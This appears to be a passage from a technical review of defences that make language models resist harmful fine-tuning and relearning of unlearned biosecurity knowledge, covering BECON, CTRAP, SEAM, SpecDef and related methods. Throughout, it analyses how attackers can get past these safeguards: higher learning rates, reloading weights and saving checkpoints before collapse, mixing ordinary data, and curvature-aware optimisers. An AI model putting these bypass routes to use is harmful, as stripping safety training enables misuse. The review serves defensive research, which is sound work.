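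Nguyen and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the curvature terms do more than shrink gradients. They measured the spectrum of one LoRA module in the last block of the language model Qwen3-0.6B and found that σmin fell and σmax rose during immunisation. This supports their account, but it covers a small part of a model less than a tenth the size of those in the main tests. They also repeated the defence with answers drawn from the model, as the theory requires. Gradients computed on such answers average to zero however steep the harmful loss is, so their length reflects curvature and not slope. The harmful scores were within 1.7 points of the released version's.

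### Harmful examples mixed with harmless ones

In the first set of tests, a provider fine-tunes the model on 1,000 customer examples, 20% of them harmful. The harmless tasks are judging film reviews (SST2), sorting news articles (AGNEWS) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Earlier work had reused some harmful questions across defence, attack and evaluation, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set for each. The table gives harmful scores in per cent. "Undefended" models had only ordinary safety training.

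| Model and harmless task | Undefended | Booster | BECON, κ terms only | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 36.29 | 14.31 | 12.49 | 11.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 34.57 | 15.88 | 13.59 | 13.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.94 | 9.06 | 20.13 | 3.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SST2 | 40.77 | 28.47 | 19.98 | 16.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AGNEWS | 39.91 | 19.22 | 14.21 | 4.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.05 | 22.13 | 8.72 | 8.15 |
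| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 33.86 | 3.96 | 7.29 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2-7B, AGNEWS | 31.00 | 3.48 | 7.10 | 2.91 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 14.54 | 2.19 | 3.62 | 2.48 |

BECON has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every row except the last. Its advantage over Booster is large on Gemma and under a point on Qwen2. Models defended with BECON also learned the harmless tasks slightly better than undefended models in all nine cases. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-2 reached 15.43% with BECON, compared with 10.90% without a defence and 16.27% with Booster. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gain with Booster and suspect that ordinary safety training overfits, making the model refuse even harmless questions.

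In the main ablation, which uses Llama-2 and GSM8K, the κ terms achieve little without the plateau term. They reduce the harmful score only to 20.13%, while the plateau term alone reduces it to 10.40% and the two together reduce it to 3.72%. (Another table in the paper gives 8.92% for the plateau term alone, in what appears to be the same test.) In each of the other eight rows, however, the κ terms alone account for at least 72% of BECON's improvement. On Qwen3-4B with GSM8K, the harmful score is even lower without the plateau term (3.05%) than with it (4.77%). The claim that immunisation needs both parts therefore rests mainly on one combination of model and task.

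A direct adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2 had harmful scores of 38.57%, 38.01% and 27.75% on the three tasks, slightly worse than with no defence. That method conditions the features that enter a final layer, while the attack here trains LoRA weights inside the network. BECON's terms use gradients with respect to those LoRA weights, and using these gradients may matter more than how accurately the terms estimate κ.

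Plateaus also suit fine-tuning services. *Antibody* points out that each update averages the gradients of harmful and harmless examples, so if the harmful gradients are negligible, the update at the start of training follows the harmless ones. The provider sets the learning rate, so the customer can't raise it to compensate. Adding harmful data does help the attacker. With 25% harmful examples on GSM8K, BECON's score rose to 7.06%, compared with 13.49% for Booster and 27.85% for the undefended model. Changing the source of the harmful examples made less difference. With 10% of the data drawn from the PureBad-100 set, BECON scored between 2.5% and 3.0% on the three tasks, and the undefended model scored between 11% and 16%.

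### Attackers who hold the weights

The open-weight tests give the attacker purely harmful data and a choice of learning rate and training time. The defender merges its own LoRA weights into the model before release, so the attacker can't undo the defence by deleting them. The next table gives harmful scores for LoRA attacks on Llama-2-7B. Its last three columns evidently come from five-epoch runs, because the paper's results at a rate of 10⁻⁵ are identical in both tests. (An epoch is one pass over the data.)

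| Defence | 5 epochs, rate 10⁻⁵ | 20 epochs, 10⁻⁵ | 100 epochs, 10⁻⁵ | 5 epochs, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 epochs, 10⁻⁴ | 5 epochs, 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 54.51 | 54.94 | 56.08 | 55.79 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 15.74 | 55.79 | 9.63 | 54.51 | 56.08 |
| Booster | 1.43 | 24.32 | 51.93 | 34.48 | 49.07 | 56.22 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 27.47 | 52.50 | 34.33 | 47.93 | 54.51 |

After five epochs at the lowest rate shown, BECON has lost hardly any of its safety. After 20 epochs more than a quarter of its answers are harmful, and after 100 epochs more than half. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

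The learning-rate results are worse for the defender, because an attacker can raise the rate without any extra work. Raising it fivefold takes the score from 1.00% to 34.33% in the same number of epochs, and raising it tenfold takes it to 47.93%. These are ordinary settings. Nguyen and colleagues trained LoRA weights at 5 × 10⁻⁴ to immunise the model, and an attack at that rate gives 54.79%. If σmax were high enough to cap the attacker's learning rate, these runs would have been unstable, but they succeeded. The attacks use AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only plain gradient descent.

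Booster does about as well as BECON here. Across all the tests, Booster had the lower score for five of the six training lengths and BECON for five of the six learning rates, mostly by small margins. The κ terms helped considerably when the provider controlled training, but they show little sign of helping against an attacker who holds the weights, which is the case where they matter most.

Most of the numbers in the table come from a single run, which can be misleading. Repeating RepNoise's 20-epoch test with two other random seeds gave 44.35% and 36.91% instead of 15.74%. BECON's three results lay between 24.57% and 27.47%. The comparison also doesn't include an undefended model, so we can't tell how many extra steps any of the defences force the attacker to take.

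In another test, the attacker trains all the weights, and BECON's harmful score stays below 6%. But the attack is very small, with 100 harmful examples, at most five epochs (about 35 updates at the paper's usual batch size), and a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁵. LoRA attacks at that rate also failed after five epochs, so this result provides little evidence about full fine-tuning with higher rates or more data.

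### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, and relearning is fine-tuning that brings it back. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether BECON's terms make relearning harder. They used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight language model, and the biosecurity questions from WMDP. The baseline, negative preference optimisation, trains the model to give lower probability to the texts it should forget, while further training on unrelated text preserves its other abilities.

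Both versions answered about 26% of the questions correctly after unlearning, which is close to guessing. Three epochs of relearning raised the baseline to 51%, but the version with BECON stayed at 26%. In a second test, which varied the number of examples, 60 examples brought the baseline to 63% and the BECON version to 36%.

The attacker trained on the same texts the defender had used for unlearning, which makes the defender's task easier because the simulated attack resembles the real one. The attack was also brief, since 60 examples at four per update make only 15 updates per epoch, compared with 500 for the attacks in TAR's main tests. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ throughout, the same rate at which BECON withstood a short attack on its refusals but not a long one.

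### Costs for legitimate users

The immunised Llama-2 keeps most of its abilities. Accuracy on MMLU falls only from 45.66% to 45.14%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rises from 38.94% to 42.54%. Accuracy falls more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (76.30% to 71.74%), and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text (58.96% to 55.26%).

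BECON's effect on harmless fine-tuning depends on the task. Accuracy after training is 93.50% on SST2, against 93.90% for a non-immunised model. It rises from 84.10% to 88.47% on AGNEWS but falls from 18.17% to 15.97% on GSM8K. In the mixed-data tests, BECON beats the baseline on GSM8K because the baseline there is a model with ordinary safety training, which reaches only 12.23% when the customer's data contains no harmful examples.

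Immunising Llama-2-7B with BECON takes 5.7 hours, about twice as long as with TAR or RepNoise in the same tests. BECON uses less memory, 60 GB against 78 and 87, because it doesn't store the model's internal activations to compute its losses.

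## Traps and collapse: making harmful training stall or ruin the model

A condition number measured at release describes the loss curvature at the attacker's starting point. For a linear probe with squared error, the number stays the same throughout training because the Hessian is the same everywhere. But an attacker who also trains other weights can change the curvature with every step.

Take a probe with two features, one of size 1 and one that the defender has shrunk to 0.01, so that κ is 10,000. The harmful label depends only on the shrunken feature, which gives the loss

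ℒ(w, s) = ½(ws − 1)²

where w is the probe's weight on that feature and s is the feature's size. Training starts at w = 0 and s = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1. If s stays fixed, gradient descent needs about 69,000 steps to bring ws halfway to its target of 1. If the attacker trains s as well, it needs 56. A larger w makes the gradient for s larger, which in turn speeds up w. By step 56 the feature has grown to about 0.74, and the κ of the probe has fallen below 2.

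### Traps

A trap is a region where harmful training settles while the harmful loss is still high. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes traps because a model that is ill-conditioned at release may not stay that way during training. Its objective simulates several harmful training steps and penalises any fall in loss beyond what the local geometry predicts. In the example above, the slope at release predicts a fall of about 0.0006 over 56 steps, but the loss falls by 0.40. The penalty steers the defender away from starting points where harmful training can quickly escape the ill-conditioning.

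The paper also introduces Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation, a measure of how much protection remains. It is extrinsic, meaning it is based on the outcome of fine-tuning rather than the curvature at release. The abstract reports, without giving figures, that the method beats curvature-only baselines on this measure across several networks and datasets while maintaining accuracy on the primary task.

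Any simulation of an attack has to stop after some number of steps, and a real attacker can continue. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) try to limit how far those later steps can move the model. Their method, CLAMP, trains the model so that each harmful update is smaller than the last. If each update is at most c times as long as the one before, with c below 1, then the updates that follow one of length u have a total length of at most cu/(1 − c). For c = 0.9 and u = 0.01, the attacker can move the model at most another 0.09, however long training lasts.

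Such a trap is nearly the opposite of an ill-conditioned valley, because its condition number κ must be small. Under plain gradient descent, the error factor 1 − ησ can have size at most c in every direction only if κ is at most (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 19 for c = 0.9. Training inside the trap therefore converges quickly, and the defence works only if the loss at the bottom is too high for the model to be useful to the attacker. The attacker also chooses the learning rate η, and if ησ exceeds 2 in a steep direction, the updates grow and can carry the model out of the trap.

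Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long fine-tuning runs on image classifiers, image generators and language models. However, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection from CLAMP and three other methods weakens substantially when the real attacker differs from the simulated one.

### The first self-destructing models

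*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name that later collapse methods adopted, although its own method sets a trap. The method searches for weights from which a useful task is easy to learn but harmful training is likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum or a saddle point (where the slope is zero but some directions still lead down). By the paper's demanding standard, the method succeeds only if an attacker would rather start from scratch than use the released model.

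The method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, uses the two-level optimisation that IMMA and TAR later adopted. Its outer loop also lowers the loss on the useful task. Raising the harmful loss is not enough for a yes-or-no task, because a model that always gives the wrong answer has a high loss, but an attacker can flip its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore measure the loss after the simulated attacker has recalibrated the outputs.

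The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". The useful task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. The attacker tried 50 combinations of settings, and the researchers repeated this search six times. The blocked model learned the harmful task about as well as a randomly initialised one. An inner loop of 16 steps was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

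Henderson and colleagues concede that an attacker can escape by resetting parts of the network. They still count this as a loss to the attacker, because resetting discards some of the expensive pre-training. That loss is small for BERT-tiny. For a large language model, starting from scratch costs far more than a failed fine-tuning run, so a defence that is merely inconvenient to break falls well short of their standard.

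### CTRAP: collapse after a simulated harmful step

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two selective unlearning defences, RepNoise and negative preference optimisation, by fine-tuning defended Llama-2-7B models on 500 harmful examples. Both defences slowed the attack at first, but after 400 steps the losses were close to those of an undefended model. Yi and colleagues blame the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact, so they want harmful training to destroy that ability.

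They define collapse as predicting one fixed token e, such as the word "error", whatever the context. The collapse loss is the average of −log p(e) over positions in ordinary dialogue, so it is low when the model has collapsed. The full objective is

min over θ of ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); general data)

The first term trains the released model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The second trains it to collapse after one simulated harmful step of size α. Booster simulates a similar step but measures the harmful loss afterwards, whereas CTRAP measures whether the model can still hold a conversation.

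The tests assume a fine-tuning service whose provider trains LoRA weights for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table gives harmful scores in per cent, averaged either over attacks with 100 to 500 purely harmful examples or over datasets that are 5% to 25% harmful. "Undefended" again means ordinary safety training.

| Model | Harmful data only: undefended | Best other defence | CTRAP | Mixed data: undefended | Best other defence | CTRAP |
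|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.4 | 32.0 | 5.2 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

CTRAP's advantage is largest when all the data are harmful, but its score on Gemma still rises from 2.5% with 300 examples to 11.3% with 500. The undefended model reaches 65.5%. Harmless fine-tuning works about as well with CTRAP as without it. Averaged over the three models, accuracy with CTRAP is 93.7% on film reviews (93.0% without it), 84.9% on news articles (85.6%) and 40.7% on school maths (40.7%).

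These scores don't show how much of the protection comes from collapse, because a refusal and a string of nonsense both count as harmless. One sample answer does break down into the repeated word "error". Yi and colleagues also write that the collapse loss rises sharply under attack, but by their formula a rising loss means the model is moving away from collapse. The plot or its description may use the opposite sign.

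The harmful score depends heavily on the size of the simulated step, α. In a test with 100 harmful examples, it was 2.2% at α = 0.1, but 8.4% at 0.05 and 10.8% at 0.5. A provider can keep customers' training close to the conditions it tuned α for, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose other conditions, and these tests don't cover that case.

### SEAM: setting harmful and useful gradients against each other

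Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, assume an attacker who does hold the weights. Their method, SEAM, ties harmful learning to the loss of general ability through the directions of two gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimises

ℒ = ℒ_ul + α·ℒ_up + β·cos(g_a, g_b)

where ℒ_ul is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, ℒ_up is the loss on refusals, and α and β are constants. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

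A harmful step of −ηg_a changes the loss on ordinary instructions by about −η(g_a · g_b). When the cosine between g_a and g_b is negative, this loss rises, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns the harmful one. Likewise, a step of harmless training then raises the harmful loss. The unlearning term ℒ_ul moves the model further from the attacker's goal, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

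The gradient of the cosine involves the Hessians of both losses, and SEAM approximates their effect from differences between gradients, as BECON does. Training uses 4,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, refusals that GPT-4o wrote for them, and 4,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Leaving out the cosine term cuts training time by about two thirds.

The main attack trains Llama-2-7B on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score from 0 to 100. Ability is the average percentage accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives roughly 25%. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

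| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At low learning rates, the SEAM model keeps refusing harmful requests, and at high rates it produces strings of disconnected words. The undefended model keeps its general ability at the same rates, so large steps alone don't explain the damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

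Before any attack, SEAM lowers the ability of Llama-2-7B only from 51.6% to 50.8%. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on school maths is 17.3%, compared with 18.8% without SEAM, and its accuracy on film reviews and news articles changes by less than half a point. SEAM lowers the ability of Llama-3.1-8B more, from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability exceeds 30%. No attack in their broader comparison on Llama-2-7B, which varied the optimiser, the amount of data and the use of LoRA, met both conditions. Three results elsewhere in the paper do:

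- On Llama-3.2-3B, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ gives a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4%.
- On Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives 12.6 and 35.5%.
- When the defender trains on seven kinds of harm and the attacker on the other seven, Llama-2-7B reaches 11.7 and 49.7% at the lowest rate.

All three are far less harmful than undefended models after the same attacks, but they miss the paper's own standard.

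### Training on both kinds of data

An attacker can respond to opposed gradients by changing direction. Suppose the attacker minimises the harmful loss plus ν times the loss on ordinary instructions. For a small enough step, both losses fall if

|g_a · g_b| / ‖g_b‖² < ν < ‖g_a‖² / |g_a · g_b|

Some ν satisfies this condition unless the gradients are exactly opposed. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.5, any ν between 0.5 and 2 satisfies it. Partly opposed gradients therefore damage the model's abilities when an attacker trains on harmful data alone, but they don't prevent a model from learning harmful answers while keeping its abilities.

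Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack with weights of up to 0.2, which would be too small in the example. Both measures still moved in the attacker's favour. Harmfulness rose from 3.1 without the extra term to 9.4 at a weight of 0.2, just under the limit of 10, and ability rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. The paper gives no results for larger weights and leaves capability-preserving attacks to future research.

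### Bad minima and noisy training

Rosati and colleagues raise three objections to bad local minima (rarity, intractability and escape by noisy training), and all three apply to traps. A minimum has to curve upwards in every direction, but at a high loss, a network with billions of weights will usually have some direction that lowers the loss.

A defender deliberately reshapes the network to create a trap, so it matters less that suitable minima are rare. The trap also need not be a true minimum, as long as leaving it takes more training steps than the attacker can run. A problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases. But a defender who can't verify that training can't escape a trap has to rely on test attacks, which can miss a way out.

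Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the escape method that Rosati and colleagues cite, adds random noise to each update, so occasional runs of uphill steps can carry the model over a barrier. The expected escape time grows very quickly with the height of the barrier relative to the noise, so the model tends to escape shallow traps sooner. More noise shortens the escape time but also disturbs everything else the model has learned.

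CTRAP and SEAM can start a collapse without a local minimum, so the rarity and intractability of local minima are no obstacle at this stage. The harmful direction only has to lead towards lost ability, which a defender can arrange with a few gradients per update. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change the average direction of training. Wang and colleagues added such noise to the attacker's gradients at two learning rates and found little effect on harmfulness or ability.

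Training that keeps lowering the harmful loss must eventually undo a collapse, because a low harmful loss requires fluent harmful answers. For example, if a collapsed model gives the word "error" a probability of 0.99 in every context, each token of a harmful answer has a probability of at most 0.01, and the attacker's loss is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. A collapse therefore lasts only if something holds the model at a high loss, such as a bad minimum, a plateau or a learning rate too large for the curvature. If the cause is a bad minimum, all three objections apply to collapse as well.

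Rosati and colleagues also conclude that future defences will have to do more than control how fast training converges. Collapse might do this, since it aims to change the model the attacker ends up with. The 250-step attacks on SEAM show that the model can be damaged quickly, but they are too short to show that the damage would survive long training.

### When the attacker keeps a copy

If harmful fine-tuning collapses the model, that attempt fails, but the attacker can reload the released weights and change the settings. Trying all five learning rates in SEAM's main test takes only 1,250 updates. Knowing that one setting ruins the model also helps the attacker choose the next.

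*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines resistance as harmfulness staying below a chosen threshold throughout training. A model that produces only nonsense meets this requirement, but it must not become harmful before it collapses, because an attacker can save the weights every few steps and keep the best version. If a model becomes harmful after 100 steps and collapses after 250, its final score looks safe, but the attacker can use weights saved before the collapse.

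Collapse is therefore a success for an open-weight defence only if no attack within the attacker's means produces, at any saved step, a model that is both harmful and capable. The standard of Henderson and colleagues also requires that the least resource-intensive successful attack, including all the failed attempts before it, use at least as many resources as training without the released model. Neither CTRAP nor SEAM comes with a measurement of that total.

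A fine-tuning service is in a better position because the customer doesn't have the original weights, has to pay for each new attempt, and each time gives the provider another chance to notice the harmful data. SEAM also largely avoids the risk noted for TAR, that a few bad examples ruin an honest customer's model. After training on ordinary instructions mixed with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B with SEAM had an ability of 50.8%, almost the same as before, and a harmfulness of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model.

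## Spectral deformation: raising curvature without changing the output

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) is designed to produce high curvature, which can keep a collapsed model from recovering. Rosati and colleagues published it in February 2026 with their analysis of the smoothness constant L. It rewrites some of a model's weight matrices to raise L without changing the outputs, and it needs no training or harmful examples.

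Two weights are enough to show the idea. Let the model be f = abx with x = 1 and the loss ½(f − y)², and suppose the model already fits the label y exactly. The Hessian is then

[[b², ab], [ab, a²]]

and its largest singular value is a² + b². With a = b = 1 the top curvature is 2, so gradient descent is stable at learning rates up to 1. With a = 1000 and b = 0.001, the model gives the same output for every x, but the top curvature is about 1,000,000 and the largest stable rate is about 0.000002.

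### When a higher L costs the attacker time

A higher L doesn't slow training by itself. Suppose the attacker wants the output to be 1.5 instead of 1. At a = 1000 and b = 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to b is 1000 × (−0.5) = −500, so one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raises b to 0.0015 and the output to 1.5. The attacker only has to find the right learning rate. κ is 1 before and after the deformation, because the Hessian at zero error has a single non-zero singular value.

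Raising the curvature in one direction slows training when the model also has to learn in another. With a third weight and a second input, the model becomes f = abx₁ + cx₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The curvature along c is 1 regardless of how the product ab is split between a and b. With a = b = 1, a learning rate of ½ halves the error in c at every step. Changing to a = 1000 and b = 0.001 raises κ from 2 to a million. The learning rate then has to be around 10⁻⁶, and halving the error in c takes about 693,000 steps.

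Rosati and colleagues say that SpecDef provably slows training in non-adversarial settings. They prove that L rises, but this doesn't guarantee a slow attack, because the convergence formulas give only upper bounds on the number of steps.

They also argue on numerical grounds that updates below a certain learning rate are too small to have any effect. Many language models fail to learn at rates under about 10⁻⁶. If the curvature makes training unstable at every rate above that minimum, no usable rate is left. However, the minimum depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to train. In the relearning tests, runs at rates under 10⁻⁶ did not succeed within 510 steps, but longer runs might have.

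### From one weight matrix to the Hessian

The Hessian is too big to write out, so a defender has to raise its largest singular value by changing something smaller. For example, if f = cbax, where a, b and c are successive weights, the second derivative of f with respect to a and c is bx. Enlarging b therefore enlarges the Hessian entry for a and c.

The same thing happens with matrices. The second derivatives that pair one layer's weights with another's form a block of the Hessian, and in many networks such a block is a product ABC, where B is the weight matrix of a layer in between. A and C depend on the inputs, the activation functions and sometimes other weights. Since no block can have a larger singular value than the whole matrix, Rosati and colleagues obtain

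σ₁(∇²ℒ) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and σᵣ the r-th largest. θ₁ is the angle between the r input directions to which A responds most strongly and the strongest output direction of BC, and θ₂ is a similar angle between B and C. The defender can pick whichever r and s give the highest bound.

The cosines are the alignment condition, and the theorem would be false without them. Suppose B multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 1,000, but A keeps only the first. The largest singular value of AB is then 1, not 1,000. The angle is 90°, so its cosine is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. A defender can't fully prevent this, because A and C depend on the attacker's data.

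Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, with layers four units wide. When they set the chosen singular value to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 over 30 random networks and the true curvature averaged 580. For a single self-attention layer, the bound averaged 261 and the true curvature averaged 1,400.

These figures describe the curvature of the network's output. The Hessian of the loss has two parts. The first, the Gauss-Newton part, depends on the network's first derivatives. The second is the network's Hessian multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The theorem controls only the second part, which vanishes when the model fits its data perfectly. Rosati and colleagues therefore assume that fine-tuning starts far from a good fit, and they note that the Gauss-Newton part can partly offset the effect later. The Gauss-Newton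 part can also add to the effect. In the two-weight example, the error was zero, so all of the curvature of 1,000,000 came from the Gauss-Newton part.

### Rewriting a layer

SpecDef starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. It multiplies the k largest singular values by a number α and leaves the rest alone, which gives

W′ = U TΣ Vᵀ, where T = diag(α, …, α, 1, …, 1)

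It then inserts a matrix S = UT⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′. S divides by α along the same directions, so SW′ = W and the model computes the same function as before. If α is 10,000 and W stretches a direction by 3, W′ stretches it by 30,000 and S brings the factor back to 3. The extra matrix is needed because an activation function usually separates two existing layers, and most activation functions don't preserve a change of scale.

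A defender might instead try to find such weights by training. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tried this on a two-layer network for handwritten digits, rewarding high total curvature and penalising any change in the output. They tested 29 reward strengths and three learning rates. No run reached high curvature while keeping the original function, although rescaling the two layers can raise curvature and leave the output exactly the same. SpecDef avoids this search because it computes its weights from a formula.

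The suggested starting value for α is the reciprocal of the lowest learning rate that works, so 10⁶ if that rate is 10⁻⁶. Smaller values were often enough. The language-model tests mostly enlarge 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, since changing more directions makes it more likely that one of them is well aligned. For ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, the whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds. The inserted matrices make the model larger. SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, grew from 360 to 876 million parameters when Rosati and colleagues rewrote all its layers.

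The printed proof that this construction raises curvature mistakenly uses the Hessian block that pairs the layers on either side of W′ and S. In one dimension, with f = csbax, the second derivative with respect to a and c is sbx. The compensation keeps sb fixed, so this entry does not depend on α. The block that pairs the earlier layer with S does grow with α, since the corresponding derivative is cbx. Rosati and colleagues used that block in their numerical check, and the argument works with it, subject to alignment.

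### Tests on Llama-3.1-8B

The language-model tests cover two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker tries to restore biosecurity knowledge that ELM, an earlier unlearning method, had removed from Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker trains the model on 1,020 of the WMDP biosecurity questions, and the model is then tested on 255 others. In the second, the attacker trains the model on harmful answers from BeaverTails, and a classifier judges its replies to 64 questions.

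Each test used the AdamW optimiser, five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and three random seeds per rate. A run stopped when the attacker's score passed 60% or the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error on ordinary text, doubled. Rosati and colleagues call the second outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defence.

Without SpecDef, the attacker passed 60% at all five rates, taking an average of 26 to 120 steps for relearning and 40 to 293 for harmful fine-tuning. The table shows the number of rates, out of five, at which all three seeds diverged.

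| Multiplier α | Relearning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 7,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 |

SpecDef works best against relearning. At α = 10,000, every relearning run broke the model within about 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near its starting value of 20%. Against harmful fine-tuning, only α = 1,000,000 was as reliable. The gap between these two values is wide, so the table doesn't show how large α has to be.

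At multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and a billion, scores on four general benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, changed by at most one percentage point. This is expected, since the model computes the same function as before, up to rounding error.

Starting from a model that already had another defence sometimes helped. After an unlearning method called GradDiff, a multiplier of 1,000 made every relearning run diverge. With TAR, a multiplier of 5,000 made every harmful fine-tuning run diverge.

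The choice of learning rates favours the defence. Rosati and colleagues tested the modified model only at rates where the unmodified model learns. But enlarging singular values makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so the modified model may well learn at rates below that range. Because the test didn't include those lower rates, it can't show whether any usable rate remains.

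### Multipliers that speed the attack up

Greater sensitivity can also help the attacker by speeding up training at low learning rates. At each step, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, raising the product ab from 1 to 1.5 takes about 22,500 steps from a = b = 1, but only 50 from a = 1000 and b = 0.001, because every change in b is multiplied by 1000. High rates, however, become unusable. At a rate of 0.01, the original model would still learn smoothly, but a single step in b would shift the modified model's output by 10 and overshoot the target.

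Both effects appear in the tests. Rosati and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, again stopping when 60% of replies were harmful or perplexity had doubled. The table gives the average number of steps, with the average final share of harmful replies in brackets.

| Multiplier | Rate 10⁻⁴ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Rate 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 (61%) | 236 (62%) | 193 (62%) |
| 1,000 | 16 (67%), some runs diverged | 10 (57%), some runs diverged | 10 (26%), all diverged |
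| 10,000 | 10 (26%), all diverged | 10 (0%), all diverged | 10 (0%), all diverged |

At the lowest rate, the smaller multiplier shortened the attack from 580 steps to 16, and at least one of the resulting models still passed the perplexity test. Rosati and colleagues say that α = 1,000 fails here and α = 10,000 succeeds.

The harmful fine-tuning results for Llama-3.1-8B have the same problem at higher multipliers. With α = 10,000 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, every run stopped at the first check, after 10 steps. Some but not all of these runs had diverged. A run stops early only if it passes 60% or its perplexity doubles, so at least one seed in three must have passed 60% without its perplexity doubling. The undefended model needed 63 to 96 steps at these rates.

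Rosati and colleagues classify such mixed results as defence by collapse, which is too generous to the defence because an attacker needs only one seed to work. However, some of the attacker's successes may be weaker than they look, because the classifier can mistake broken text for harmful text and a model's perplexity can rise considerably before it doubles.

SpecDef can undo another defence, RepNoise. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a model protected by RepNoise alone gave about 10% harmful replies after 2,597 steps. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, harmful replies passed 60% in about 40 steps in all three runs, and none of the runs diverged. They suggest that RepNoise may work by lowering curvature, and that SpecDef would reverse this by raising it.

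They attribute the speed-up to larger gradients, an explanation that fits plain gradient descent better than Adam. They regard small multipliers as outside the method's intended use. A defender using SpecDef has to find a multiplier large enough for every learning rate, since one that is too small may be worse than none.

### Optimisers that use curvature

An optimiser that estimates curvature could take short steps in steep directions and long ones elsewhere, which SpecDef is meant to prevent. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimisers on the relearning task. Sophia and AdaHessian each estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives one curvature per weight. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update's singular values are roughly equal.

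Sophia did worst. Without SpecDef, it restored the knowledge in 36 to 60 steps, but at α = 1,000 every run diverged within about 20 steps. AdaHessian did slightly better at α = 1,000, where some runs at its lowest learning rate did not diverge, but all its runs diverged at α = 10,000.

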